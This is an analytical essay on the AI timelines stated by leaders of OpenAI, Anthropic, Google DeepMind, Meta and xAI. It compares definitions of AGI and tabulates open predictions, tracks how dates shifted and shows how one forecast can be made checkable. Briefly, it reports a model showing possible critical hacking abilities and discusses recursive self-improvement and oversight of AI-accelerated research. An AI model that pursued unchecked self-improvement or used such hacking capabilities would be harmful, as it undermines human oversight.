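# AI developers' stated timelines and society's capacity to adapt

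## Who makes these forecasts and what their words mean

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as doing most jobs as well as a person can or carrying out research without supervision. Academics, forecasting groups and investors make such estimates, as do frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Many of the dates these companies' leaders have given in public fall between 2026 and 2030. The leaders expect a large change, which Demis Hassabis describes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* as "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

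Dates like these raise the questions of whether they are believable and whether workplaces, laws and people could adjust in time if they were. The answers can differ, since a date could be five years too early and the adjustment could still be too slow. Both answers depend on exactly what the speaker claimed, which is often unclear because the main terms have no agreed meaning and people use "timeline" for several kinds of statement.

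### The developers and why their dates matter

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, speaks on this subject mainly through its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reorganised its AI work around "superintelligence" in 2025, and Fortune (2025) noted that Meta can pay for this with an advertising business that brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the Grok models and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

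AI developers see models that nobody outside their companies has seen. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei bases part of his case on "how even the next few months of models are shaping up", which no outside forecaster could check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rare look at one such model. In August 2026, OpenAI staff found preliminary evidence that the model, called Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and the company moved work on it into more secure research environments.

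AI developers also direct AI spending. OpenAI announced its research targets together with a $1.4 trillion computing plan, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. SpaceX put $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. A developer who expects a breakthrough in two years buys the chips that make it more likely, which an academic forecaster can't do.

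Governments repeat the dates too. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), the president of the European Commission argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when officials negotiated the current one, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, according to the text posted by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. More than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement. They traced it to remarks by Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. The Commission responded with a much weaker claim than von der Leyen's. It said it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only observing that progress had been faster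 than older forecasts, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

Altman told Donald Trump shortly before the 2025 inauguration that the industry would deliver human-level AI during his term, according to a New York Times report that Axios cites in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off*.

### AGI, powerful AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. According to Axios, much of the industry has settled on roughly these meanings, though nobody can be sure that everyone using the words agrees. The developers' own definitions do vary.

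OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no economic test. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which sounds more like a product than either definition. The company has also begun to use the word less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts Altman's new statement of principles with the 2018 charter and sums up the change as "less AGI, more power question".

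Hassabis uses a broader definition, in which AGI is "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", so a system that excels at most things but is very poor at one does not qualify. Researchers at Google DeepMind have twice tried to make this measurable. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes their "Levels of AGI" scale, which rates a system "Competent" if it performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" requires the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming everyone.

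*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the newer attempt, splits intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes testing a system and a large sample of people on the same unpublished tasks, then plotting where the system falls in the human range on each faculty. The sample would represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, whereas the older scale used skilled adults, so the 50th percentile is a lower bar on the newer scale.

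Musk's standard for AGI is higher, and it changes. He typically means technology smarter than the smartest human, Molla notes in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*. More recently he has talked of AI that exceeds "the sum of all human intelligence", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*.

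Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI", and Amodei's definition of it is the most detailed of these definitions. The system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It can use every tool available to a person working remotely, and it works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies can run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". When Anthropic described powerful AI to the White House in March 2025, its published summary listed four properties but left out the copies and the speed, which are the basis for comparing the system to a country.

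Fortune found no agreed formal definition of superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declared it "now in sight" in a 2025 letter that VentureBeat read as a dig at OpenAI's focus on automating work. OpenAI's own wording is stricter than most. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, an April 2026 OpenAI policy paper describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Goldman (2026), covering the same paper for Fortune, left out the condition about AI help. Without it, the standard is considerably easier to meet, because an expert with a good AI model is much harder to outperform than an expert alone.

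A system might do most office, programming and design work better than the staff who do it today, but be unable to retain what it learned last month. It would be AGI under OpenAI's charter if that work adds up to most of what the economy pays for. It would not be AGI by Hassabis's definition, because brains learn and remember. Burnell and colleagues would place it near the top of the human range in reasoning and below the median in memory, and they expect a system with a gap like that to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. A datacenter full of bodiless Nobel-level minds would be powerful AI by Amodei's definition, but whether it would outperform people at "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's charter requires, depends on how much weight nursing, building and cooking are given.

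*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several families of definition to assess the claim that existing systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. The useful result is the disagreement between definitions, which better models will not necessarily resolve because the definitions measure different things.

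Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI decides when people can say "we have arrived", which can move company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Most of those who might set the definition have a commercial interest in it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI, and pointed to Claude's skill at coding, which is what Claude is best known for. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats this as typical of how companies mix their definitions of AGI with the features of their current products.

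Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement about timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that even people who share a definition, an employer and the same data disagree substantially about timing.

### Four kinds of statement

Some stated timelines are forecasts, claims about what will probably happen. Anthropic told the White House, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Hassabis is vaguer, writing that AGI is "probably only a few short years away". Events can prove a forecast wrong if the forecaster has defined the predicted outcome precisely enough.

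An internal target, unlike a forecast, is a date that a company works towards, and its staff may think they are unlikely to meet it. OpenAI set two targets: an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and an automated AI researcher, able to carry out larger projects on its own, by March 2028. The company judges its own progress, and in September it announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". In June, Altman and Pachocki had tied the March 2028 date to a weaker claim, an "internal belief" that AI systems working alongside staff "may" by then be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, which could happen even if OpenAI had not built an automated researcher.

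Some statements claim only that something is possible. Amodei writes that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and adds that it could be considerably further out. Almost no outcome could contradict this. A few paragraphs later he makes forecasts, though without numerical probabilities, giving "a decent chance" that it arrives in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it arrives in the next few. This difference is easily lost, even within one company. Anthropic's "we expect" statement to the White House cited an earlier Amodei essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, as its source, but Amodei himself summarizes what he wrote there with the "could be" sentence.

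Finally, a warning is meant to change what people do. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) is "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and he calls for internationally coordinated limits on its pace. His dates are conditional on AI development continuing "along its current path". If governments took his advice and progress slowed, a missed date would be evidence that the warning had worked. A warning can also deserve attention when the outcome it describes is unlikely, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. But the same essay also contains a plain forecast, so readers have to tell the two apart sentence by sentence in texts like this. Based on internal results, Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own more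 capable successors.

### Three dates for one capability

Even a clear forecast leaves open whether its date refers to a capability's development, release or wide use. A capability exists inside a company once its researchers get a model to perform the task. The company may release it weeks or months later, or never. Wide use comes later still, once most of the people and firms who could benefit have changed how they work. Economists call this process diffusion.

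Safety work can lengthen the time between a model's creation and its release. Hassabis proposes that developers share their strongest models with a standards body for testing up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI restricted Astra for security reasons, which slowed its own work on the model. The gap between release and wide use is usually longer. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the distance between what AI could do and what most people did with it "immense". In a 2026 remark that Lockwood quotes, Amodei suspects powerful AI will exist in much less than five years, but allows another one to five years for it to spread into office jobs. If the capability appeared at the end of 2027, it would spread into office jobs sometime between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032.

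Outside experts put the dates much further apart. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, as Sarma and colleagues report, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions. By the review's estimate, wording shifts answers by ten to fifteen years even within a single definition, which would still leave most of the gap.

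Which date matters depends on the concern. Large-scale job losses require wide use of AI, but models can speed up AI research before they are released, because their developers use them first.

### What it means for a society to adapt

Societies adapt to a technology largely by building things around it. Altman and Pachocki give the example of the car, which became broadly beneficial because of seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences, crash testing and roads. For each of these, somebody had to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. The time this takes is the adaptation time, which may be months for a worker learning a new tool and many years for a legislature. The important comparison is between the adaptation time and the lead time, which is the time left before the capability is due. Von der Leyen's speech contained an example of the two in conflict. She expected human-like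 reasoning from machines within a year, while the EU was running on a budget designed in 2019 and 2020, with 90% of the money allocated in advance and flexible arrangements worth less than 4%.

OpenAI has described two views of whether society can adapt to AI through conventional policy. On one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and people will have the chance to adjust with the usual policy tools. On the other, superintelligence arrives and spreads at unprecedented speed, and OpenAI concedes that typical regulation might not be able to do much. The date of AGI does not settle which view is right, because society may need to adapt before then. Pachocki points out that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

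## Finding what each company has said

To compare lead times with adaptation times, a reader first needs to know what the developers have predicted. A complete record of a prediction includes the date of the statement, the speaker, the capability, the expected year and how confident the speaker was. The speakers' own essays, posts and recordings usually contain most of this. News reports can help a reader find a statement, but reporters often omit or change part of it.

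Developers tend to give a number of years rather than a calendar year, so the date of the statement matters as much as the number. In a 2023 statement, "within the next ten years" means by 2033. If a 2026 article quotes the phrase without its date, it appears to mean by 2036.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has the longest record of such statements. In May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman and fellow OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It defines superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The sentence about the next ten years doesn't use the word "superintelligence", though, and a system somewhat better than experts in most domains could fall well short of that definition.

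Six weeks later, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI follow human intentions), gave an earlier date for a more capable system. They wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". In a footnote, they said that they were very uncertain about the speed of progress, and that they had chosen the term "superintelligence" over "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level". They gave a new team four years to work out how to control such a system. That deadline fell in mid-2027, well before the end of the decade, which suggests they wanted the solution ready early. It is weak evidence of when they expected to need it.

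Altman's next estimate, in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), was looser: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". He added that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is almost 14. Altman published the post on 23 September 2024, so those figures give a window from March 2030 to June 2038.

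In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The essay gives no year for AGI, though readers could easily mistake this sentence for a date. A company can know how to build something and still need many years to do it. Altman did give a timeframe in a Bloomberg interview that TIME quoted the same month, saying that AGI would "probably get developed during [Trump's] term", which ends on 20 January 2029. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term". OpenAI's own contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, according to TIME. A record that lists the capability only as "AGI" therefore leaves unclear which definition the speaker meant.

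Altman was more careful about degrees of confidence in his next long essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expected the following decade to be "wildly different" from anything before it, though perhaps not in the most important ways.

That September he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things that people cannot. This is the most confident of Altman's dated statements, but also one of the easiest to satisfy, because calculators already do things that people cannot. He said more specifically in the same interview that in "another couple of years" it would become very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans could not make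 on their own. He thought that would start to feel like superintelligence. This suggests a date of about late 2027.

OpenAI announced its research targets in a livestream in October 2025. Altman said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The second target is still open, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards it.

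At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that OpenAI might be only a couple of years from "early versions of true superintelligence". If that was right, he said, by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) has the fullest wording. The claim has a precise date, but there is no accepted way to measure the world's intellectual capacity, so people could disagree about whether it had come true.

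Besides the March 2028 target, the plan that Altman and Pachocki published in June 2026 includes their broader belief that, within a few years, how fast AI advances will depend mainly on research done by AI itself. They give no probability for this and don't say how anyone would recognise that it had happened.

Altman's most recent statements give no year. In early December 2026, he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). The deadline is therefore the launch of those models, and OpenAI decides when to launch them.

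In a podcast that the venture capital firm a16z released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too quickly for people to control or understand it. His remark is closer to a warning than to a forecast. The singularity has no agreed threshold, as Sanders (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, and Altman mentioned 2029 only as a year about which he could predict nothing with confidence. According to a Chinese translation of the conversation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he thought that people in 2000 could foresee 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could still roughly make out 2025, but that he could no longer see even three years ahead. He also argued that AI companies should agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the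 singularity is near*.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In his best-known early estimate, from an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that in two to three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour of conversation. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he used a higher standard, powerful AI, and wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House gave a date of late 2026 or early 2027 for powerful AI. By January 2026, Amodei saw a "decent chance" that it was one to two years away.

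Amodei's latest estimate, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, depends on AI's "scaling laws", which describe how models' general abilities grow as developers use more computing power. These laws have held for over a decade. Amodei writes that if they continue "for only a year or two longer, we are likely to get" powerful AI, which would mean roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. But "likely" applies only if the trend holds, and he gives no probability that it will. A reader who thinks the trend has an 80% chance of holding, and who takes "likely" to mean 70%, would put the chance that the trend holds and leads to powerful AI at 56%.

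In spring 2025, Hassabis told interviewers that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. He later narrowed this to 2030, give or take a year. In his July 2026 essay, he went back to a looser estimate of "a few short years" and placed humanity in "the foothills of the singularity". He also acknowledged in the essay that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here".

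Among these leaders, only Musk has a more demanding definition of AGI than Hassabis. Hassabis has consistently given his definition alongside his forecasts, so his dates are easier to compare with one another than Altman's, which refer at different times to AGI, superintelligence, "early versions" of superintelligence and models that do surprising things.

### Meta and xAI

Meta has given little indication of when it expects superintelligence. In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that it was "in sight" but gave no year. He also wrote that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive for the path the technology takes. That timeframe applies to society's choices, and superintelligence itself might come earlier or later.

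Musk, by contrast, gives dates freely, mostly in interviews and posts rather than in documents from xAI, and has done so since before xAI existed. He told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he posted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. By January 2025, TIME was reporting his view that AI could outsmart humans by 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be by 2027 at the latest, and that it would be smarter than all of humanity combined in 2030 or 2031.

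### The claims that are still open

The table lists the main claims whose dates had not passed by early December 2026, apart from those about robots and jobs. It leaves out Zuckerberg's letter, Altman's December remarks and Hassabis's "few short years", none of which includes a specific year. Where a speaker said how far off something was, the fourth column converts that into a date. "Via" marks a statement known from a news report.

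| Said | Speaker | Capability | Expected | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Exceeds experts in most domains; output of a very large corporation | By May 2033 | "conceivable" |
| July 2023 | Leike, Sutskever | Superintelligence | By the end of the decade | "could" |
| Sept 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2038 | "possible"; may take longer |
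| Jan 2025 | Altman, via TIME | AGI | By 20 January 2029 | "probably" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "expect" |
| Sept 2025 | Altman, via Fortune | Discoveries humans could not make alone | About late 2027 | "very plausible" |
| Sept 2025 | Altman, via Fortune | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | "very surprised" if not |
| Oct 2025 | Altman, via Engadget | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | "plausible"; a company target |
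| Jan 2026 | Musk | Smarter than any single human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | High for 2027 |
| Jan 2026 | Musk | Smarter than all humans combined | 2030 or 2031 | Probable |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | 2027 to early 2028 | "a decent chance" |
| Feb 2026 | Altman, via ANI | Early versions of superintelligence | About early 2028 | "may" |
| Feb 2026 | Altman, via ANI | More intellectual capacity in data centres than outside | End of 2028 | "could", if the previous claim is right |
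| By mid-2026 | Hassabis | AGI | 2029 to 2031 | Give or take a year |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "likely", if scaling laws hold |
| June 2026 | Altman, Pachocki | AI research sets the pace of progress | "next few years" | "believe" |

The dates cluster between 2027 and 2030. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because about half of the rows come from Altman and many of the claims are only that something could happen.

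### Which dates have moved

A fixed year gets one year closer every year, so a forecaster who keeps saying that something is the same number of years away is moving the expected year later.

Musk has pushed back his dates for AI smarter than any single human. In March 2024 he expected it by the end of 2025, at most 21 months away. In January 2026 he still expected it to take another one to two years. Over the same 22 months, he moved his date for AI smarter than everyone combined from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. His statements in 2020 and 2024 had both pointed to 2025 for the first milestone, so he began to move that date only when it was close.

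Amodei's dates have slipped more slowly. His 2023 window ran from August 2025 to August 2026. The window in his June 2026 essay, written 34 months after the first prediction, runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028, about 22 months later. Much of that slip comes from a change in what he was predicting. The 2023 window was for a model that could pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation, which is far less capable than the country of geniuses he was predicting in 2026. It is fairer to compare only his statements about powerful AI, where his earliest date moved from 2026 in the October 2024 essay to mid-2027 in the June 2026 essay. That is a slip of between six and eighteen months, though he did say in 2024 that it could take much longer.

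Hassabis, by contrast, moved his range earlier, from 2030–2035 to 2029–2031. The late end moved four years and the early end only one, so he mostly dropped later dates rather than adding earlier ones.

Altman's dates for superintelligence also moved earlier. In September 2024 he gave 2030 at the earliest, and in February 2026 he gave about early 2028, though for "early versions". A few months before the later statement, he had told *Die Welt* that discoveries beyond human reach would feel like something to "properly call superintelligence", which is a lower standard than the one in OpenAI's 2023 posts. The statements alone aren't enough to tell how much of the two-year difference comes from faster progress and how much from an easier definition.

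OpenAI's March 2028 target is the only date here that has stayed fixed and come substantially closer. It was 29 months away when Altman announced it and 15 months away in December 2026. In June, however, Altman and Pachocki tied the date to a weaker claim than the original one.

Altman, meanwhile, now expects AI to change the economy later than he once did. In an August 2026 interview, he said that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had thought it would quickly upend the software industry, but that companies and people change their habits more slowly than he had expected. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he admitted that he still handles email by copying and pasting and keeps to-do lists by hand, although his own company makes a tool that could do this for him. A record with a single column for "Altman's AI timeline" would miss both changes in his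 views, because he now expects capabilities sooner and their effects later.

### How records go wrong

Qualifiers are easily lost when a speech is quoted. ANI's version of Altman's New Delhi speech has "If we are right" before the claim about data centres. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) prints almost the same quotation without those four words, which turns a conditional claim about 2028 into a flat statement. Sharma, in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*, words the condition as "If our predictions hold" and includes a line that the other two leave out: "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration." ANI and Sharma both put what seems to be the same sentence in quotation marks, so at least one of them must be paraphrasing. Only a recording or an official transcript would settle what Altman said.

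The March 2028 target changed even more in retelling. Altman called it plausible. The Information described it as a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI "expects", and attributed it to Pachocki. The Decoder reported that the company aims to complete a "fully autonomous" researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI itself described a system that can work "under human supervision". The word "researcher" can also mislead, because Pachocki said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Someone who relied on these news reports could judge OpenAI against a promise of full autonomy that the company's own description doesn't contain.

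Press coverage can also distort numbers. After quoting Altman's "a few thousand days", VentureBeat noted that a thousand days is roughly 2.7 years, much sooner than the five years most experts estimate. A thousand days would put superintelligence in June 2027, almost three years before the earliest date that "a few thousand" can reasonably mean.

An old statement can also reappear under a new date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, opens by calling the *Die Welt* remark possibly Altman's "boldest prediction yet". The article is dated 21 June 2026, but according to a note at the bottom, a version first appeared in September 2025. A reader who missed the note would count "another couple of years" from the wrong month and put the scientific discoveries in mid-2028 instead of late 2027. They might also conclude that Altman had become more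 cautious since his February speech, although he made the remark five months before it. Podcasts carry a similar risk. Altman had already appeared on a16z's show in October 2025, so "Altman told the a16z podcast" does not identify which statement is meant.

Reporters sometimes conflate capabilities as well. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop* introduces the May 2023 post with the phrase "Artificial general intelligence, also known as superintelligence", although the post defines superintelligence as something well beyond AGI. The article also dates the post to a Wednesday, but it was published on 22 May 2023, a Monday. The wrong day hardly matters here, but checking such details is a quick way to tell how closely a reporter read the original.

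Statements are easy to attribute to the wrong speaker. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* calls the same post "Altman's prediction", immediately after noting that he had two co-authors. Treating one executive's view as the company's is riskier, because executives of the same company can disagree. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked Hassabis and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before and Hassabis said just after, so neither answer can be reported as Google's.

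Statements made in a company's name have the reverse problem, since the people who held the belief may leave. "We believe it could arrive this decade" is still on OpenAI's website, but both people who wrote it have left, and OpenAI disbanded their team in 2024. The claim stays in the record under their names and its 2023 date. Only a newer statement can show whether OpenAI still believes it.

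## Turning a statement into a prediction that can be checked

Even with an exact record of what a developer said, a reader may not be able to tell whether the prediction came true. To make it checkable, someone has to settle six things in advance: the capability, the deadline, the probability, the conditions under which the prediction applies, the resolution criteria (the observations that will decide whether it came true) and who will judge. Anyone who waits until after the deadline to settle them can pick the reading that suits the result.

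Anthropic's March 2025 statement about powerful AI makes a good example. The company published it in two versions that differ in important ways, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did most of the conversion in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

### The deadline and the probability

On the web page announcing its advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expects powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". In the document it submitted, Anthropic (2025) is more cautious and anticipates that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Without the word "early", the window runs to the end of 2027. Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, or the first six on a charitable reading.

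"Expect" usually implies a probability above 50%. "Could" has no clear minimum, and even a 1% chance would technically be enough. "As soon as" weakens the claim further, because it gives the earliest date in a range rather than the middle. But Anthropic was asking the government to plan around the technology, including by building 50 gigawatts of power capacity for AI by 2027, which would be strange advice if the company thought the chance was 1%. Greenblatt reads "could" as a substantial chance, perhaps 25% or more.

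| | Web page | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "expect" | "could emerge as soon as" |
| Window closes | End of April 2027, or end of June on a charitable reading | End of December 2027 |
| Implied probability | Above 50% | Roughly 25% |
| Stated basis | Amodei's essay, with Anthropic's newest models as further evidence | "current research trajectories" |

The submission also contains a much firmer sentence: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Greenblatt suggests that this implies a probability of about 80% by January 2029. This doesn't settle which reading of the earlier date is right, because a forecaster could consistently assign a 25% chance by mid-2027 and an 80% chance by January 2029, leaving a 55% chance that the technology is built in the 18 months between. For the rest of his analysis, Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant around 50% by early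 2027.

### The capability and the criteria

"Matching or exceeding" a Nobel Prize winner is hard to check directly, so Greenblatt asked what such a system would be able to do. He came up with three tests:

- **AI research.** AI can advance AI itself with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
- **Other science.** In most relevant fields, AI can do virtually all the research work at a given company or laboratory that a person could do remotely.
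- **Office work.** AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover a substantial share of that work in the United States, perhaps more than 25%.

The tests are about what AI can do, so a system that a company keeps secret could pass them. AI also doesn't have to take over every laboratory at once, since there may not be enough chips for that. Greenblatt would count Anthropic's prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the three.

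This rule defines when the prediction has failed but not when it has come true. If AI has automated AI research by July 2027 but still can't do most office jobs, the prediction will have neither clearly failed nor clearly come true. The simplest fix is to judge the prediction by the AI research test alone. Greenblatt regards that test as the minimum that Anthropic's statement implies, and the other two tests would take longer to judge because AI would first need to learn the details of each workplace.

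Criteria that look clear in advance can turn out to be ambiguous. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that after a run of AI proofs she decided she had clearly been wrong, but found the case less clear when she went back to score the prediction.

Another forecast in the submission is much easier to check because it concerns electrical power, which engineers can measure. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Someone would still need to decide whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year, and how to judge the forecast if a developer trained such a model with less power.

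### The conditions and the judge

Most forecasts assume that nobody deliberately stops the work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates that apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress. Neither version of Anthropic's statement has such a condition. The omission became relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If powerful AI then arrives a few months late, Anthropic's supporters could blame the delay. It would be fair to extend the deadline by the length of any pause, so that a two-week pause adds only two weeks.

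Choosing who judges the prediction is harder. Greenblatt thinks AI company employees could assess the AI research test fairly easily. But they have an interest in the answer, and outsiders see little of the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

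Judges can disagree even when the criteria are explicit. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It is met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

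The best available judge is probably an outside body that can see the company's evidence and disclose when the company has redacted something important. METR had both rights, though readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

### Milestones before the deadline

A prediction for 2027 is more useful if people can start checking it in 2026. Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what the company should expect to see in the meantime if its prediction was right. He assumed that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027 and based the pattern of progress up to that point on *AI 2027*.

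In that scenario, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt estimated that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind, where the scenario had been in June 2025. From that point, the scenario takes 27 months to reach that level. To reach it by March 2027, the real world would have only 17 months, or about 60% of the time. Greenblatt compressed the schedule of the scenario's milestones to fit and adjusted some of them by judgement.

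The main measure is how much AI speeds up research engineers, the staff who write and run the code for AI experiments. A threefold speed-up means AI help is as valuable to the company as having its engineers do all their engineering work, including meetings, three times as fast.

| Month | Milestone | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers sped up 1.8 times; AI usually completes day-long tasks | Speed-up roughly met by April |
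| June 2026 | Engineers sped up almost 3 times; AI usually completes two-week tasks | Disputed |
| September 2026 | Engineers sped up 5 times; AI usually completes tasks of many months | Speed-up probably met by October; tasks unclear |
| December 2026 | AI automates virtually all research engineering | Not shown |
| February 2027 | AI automates virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
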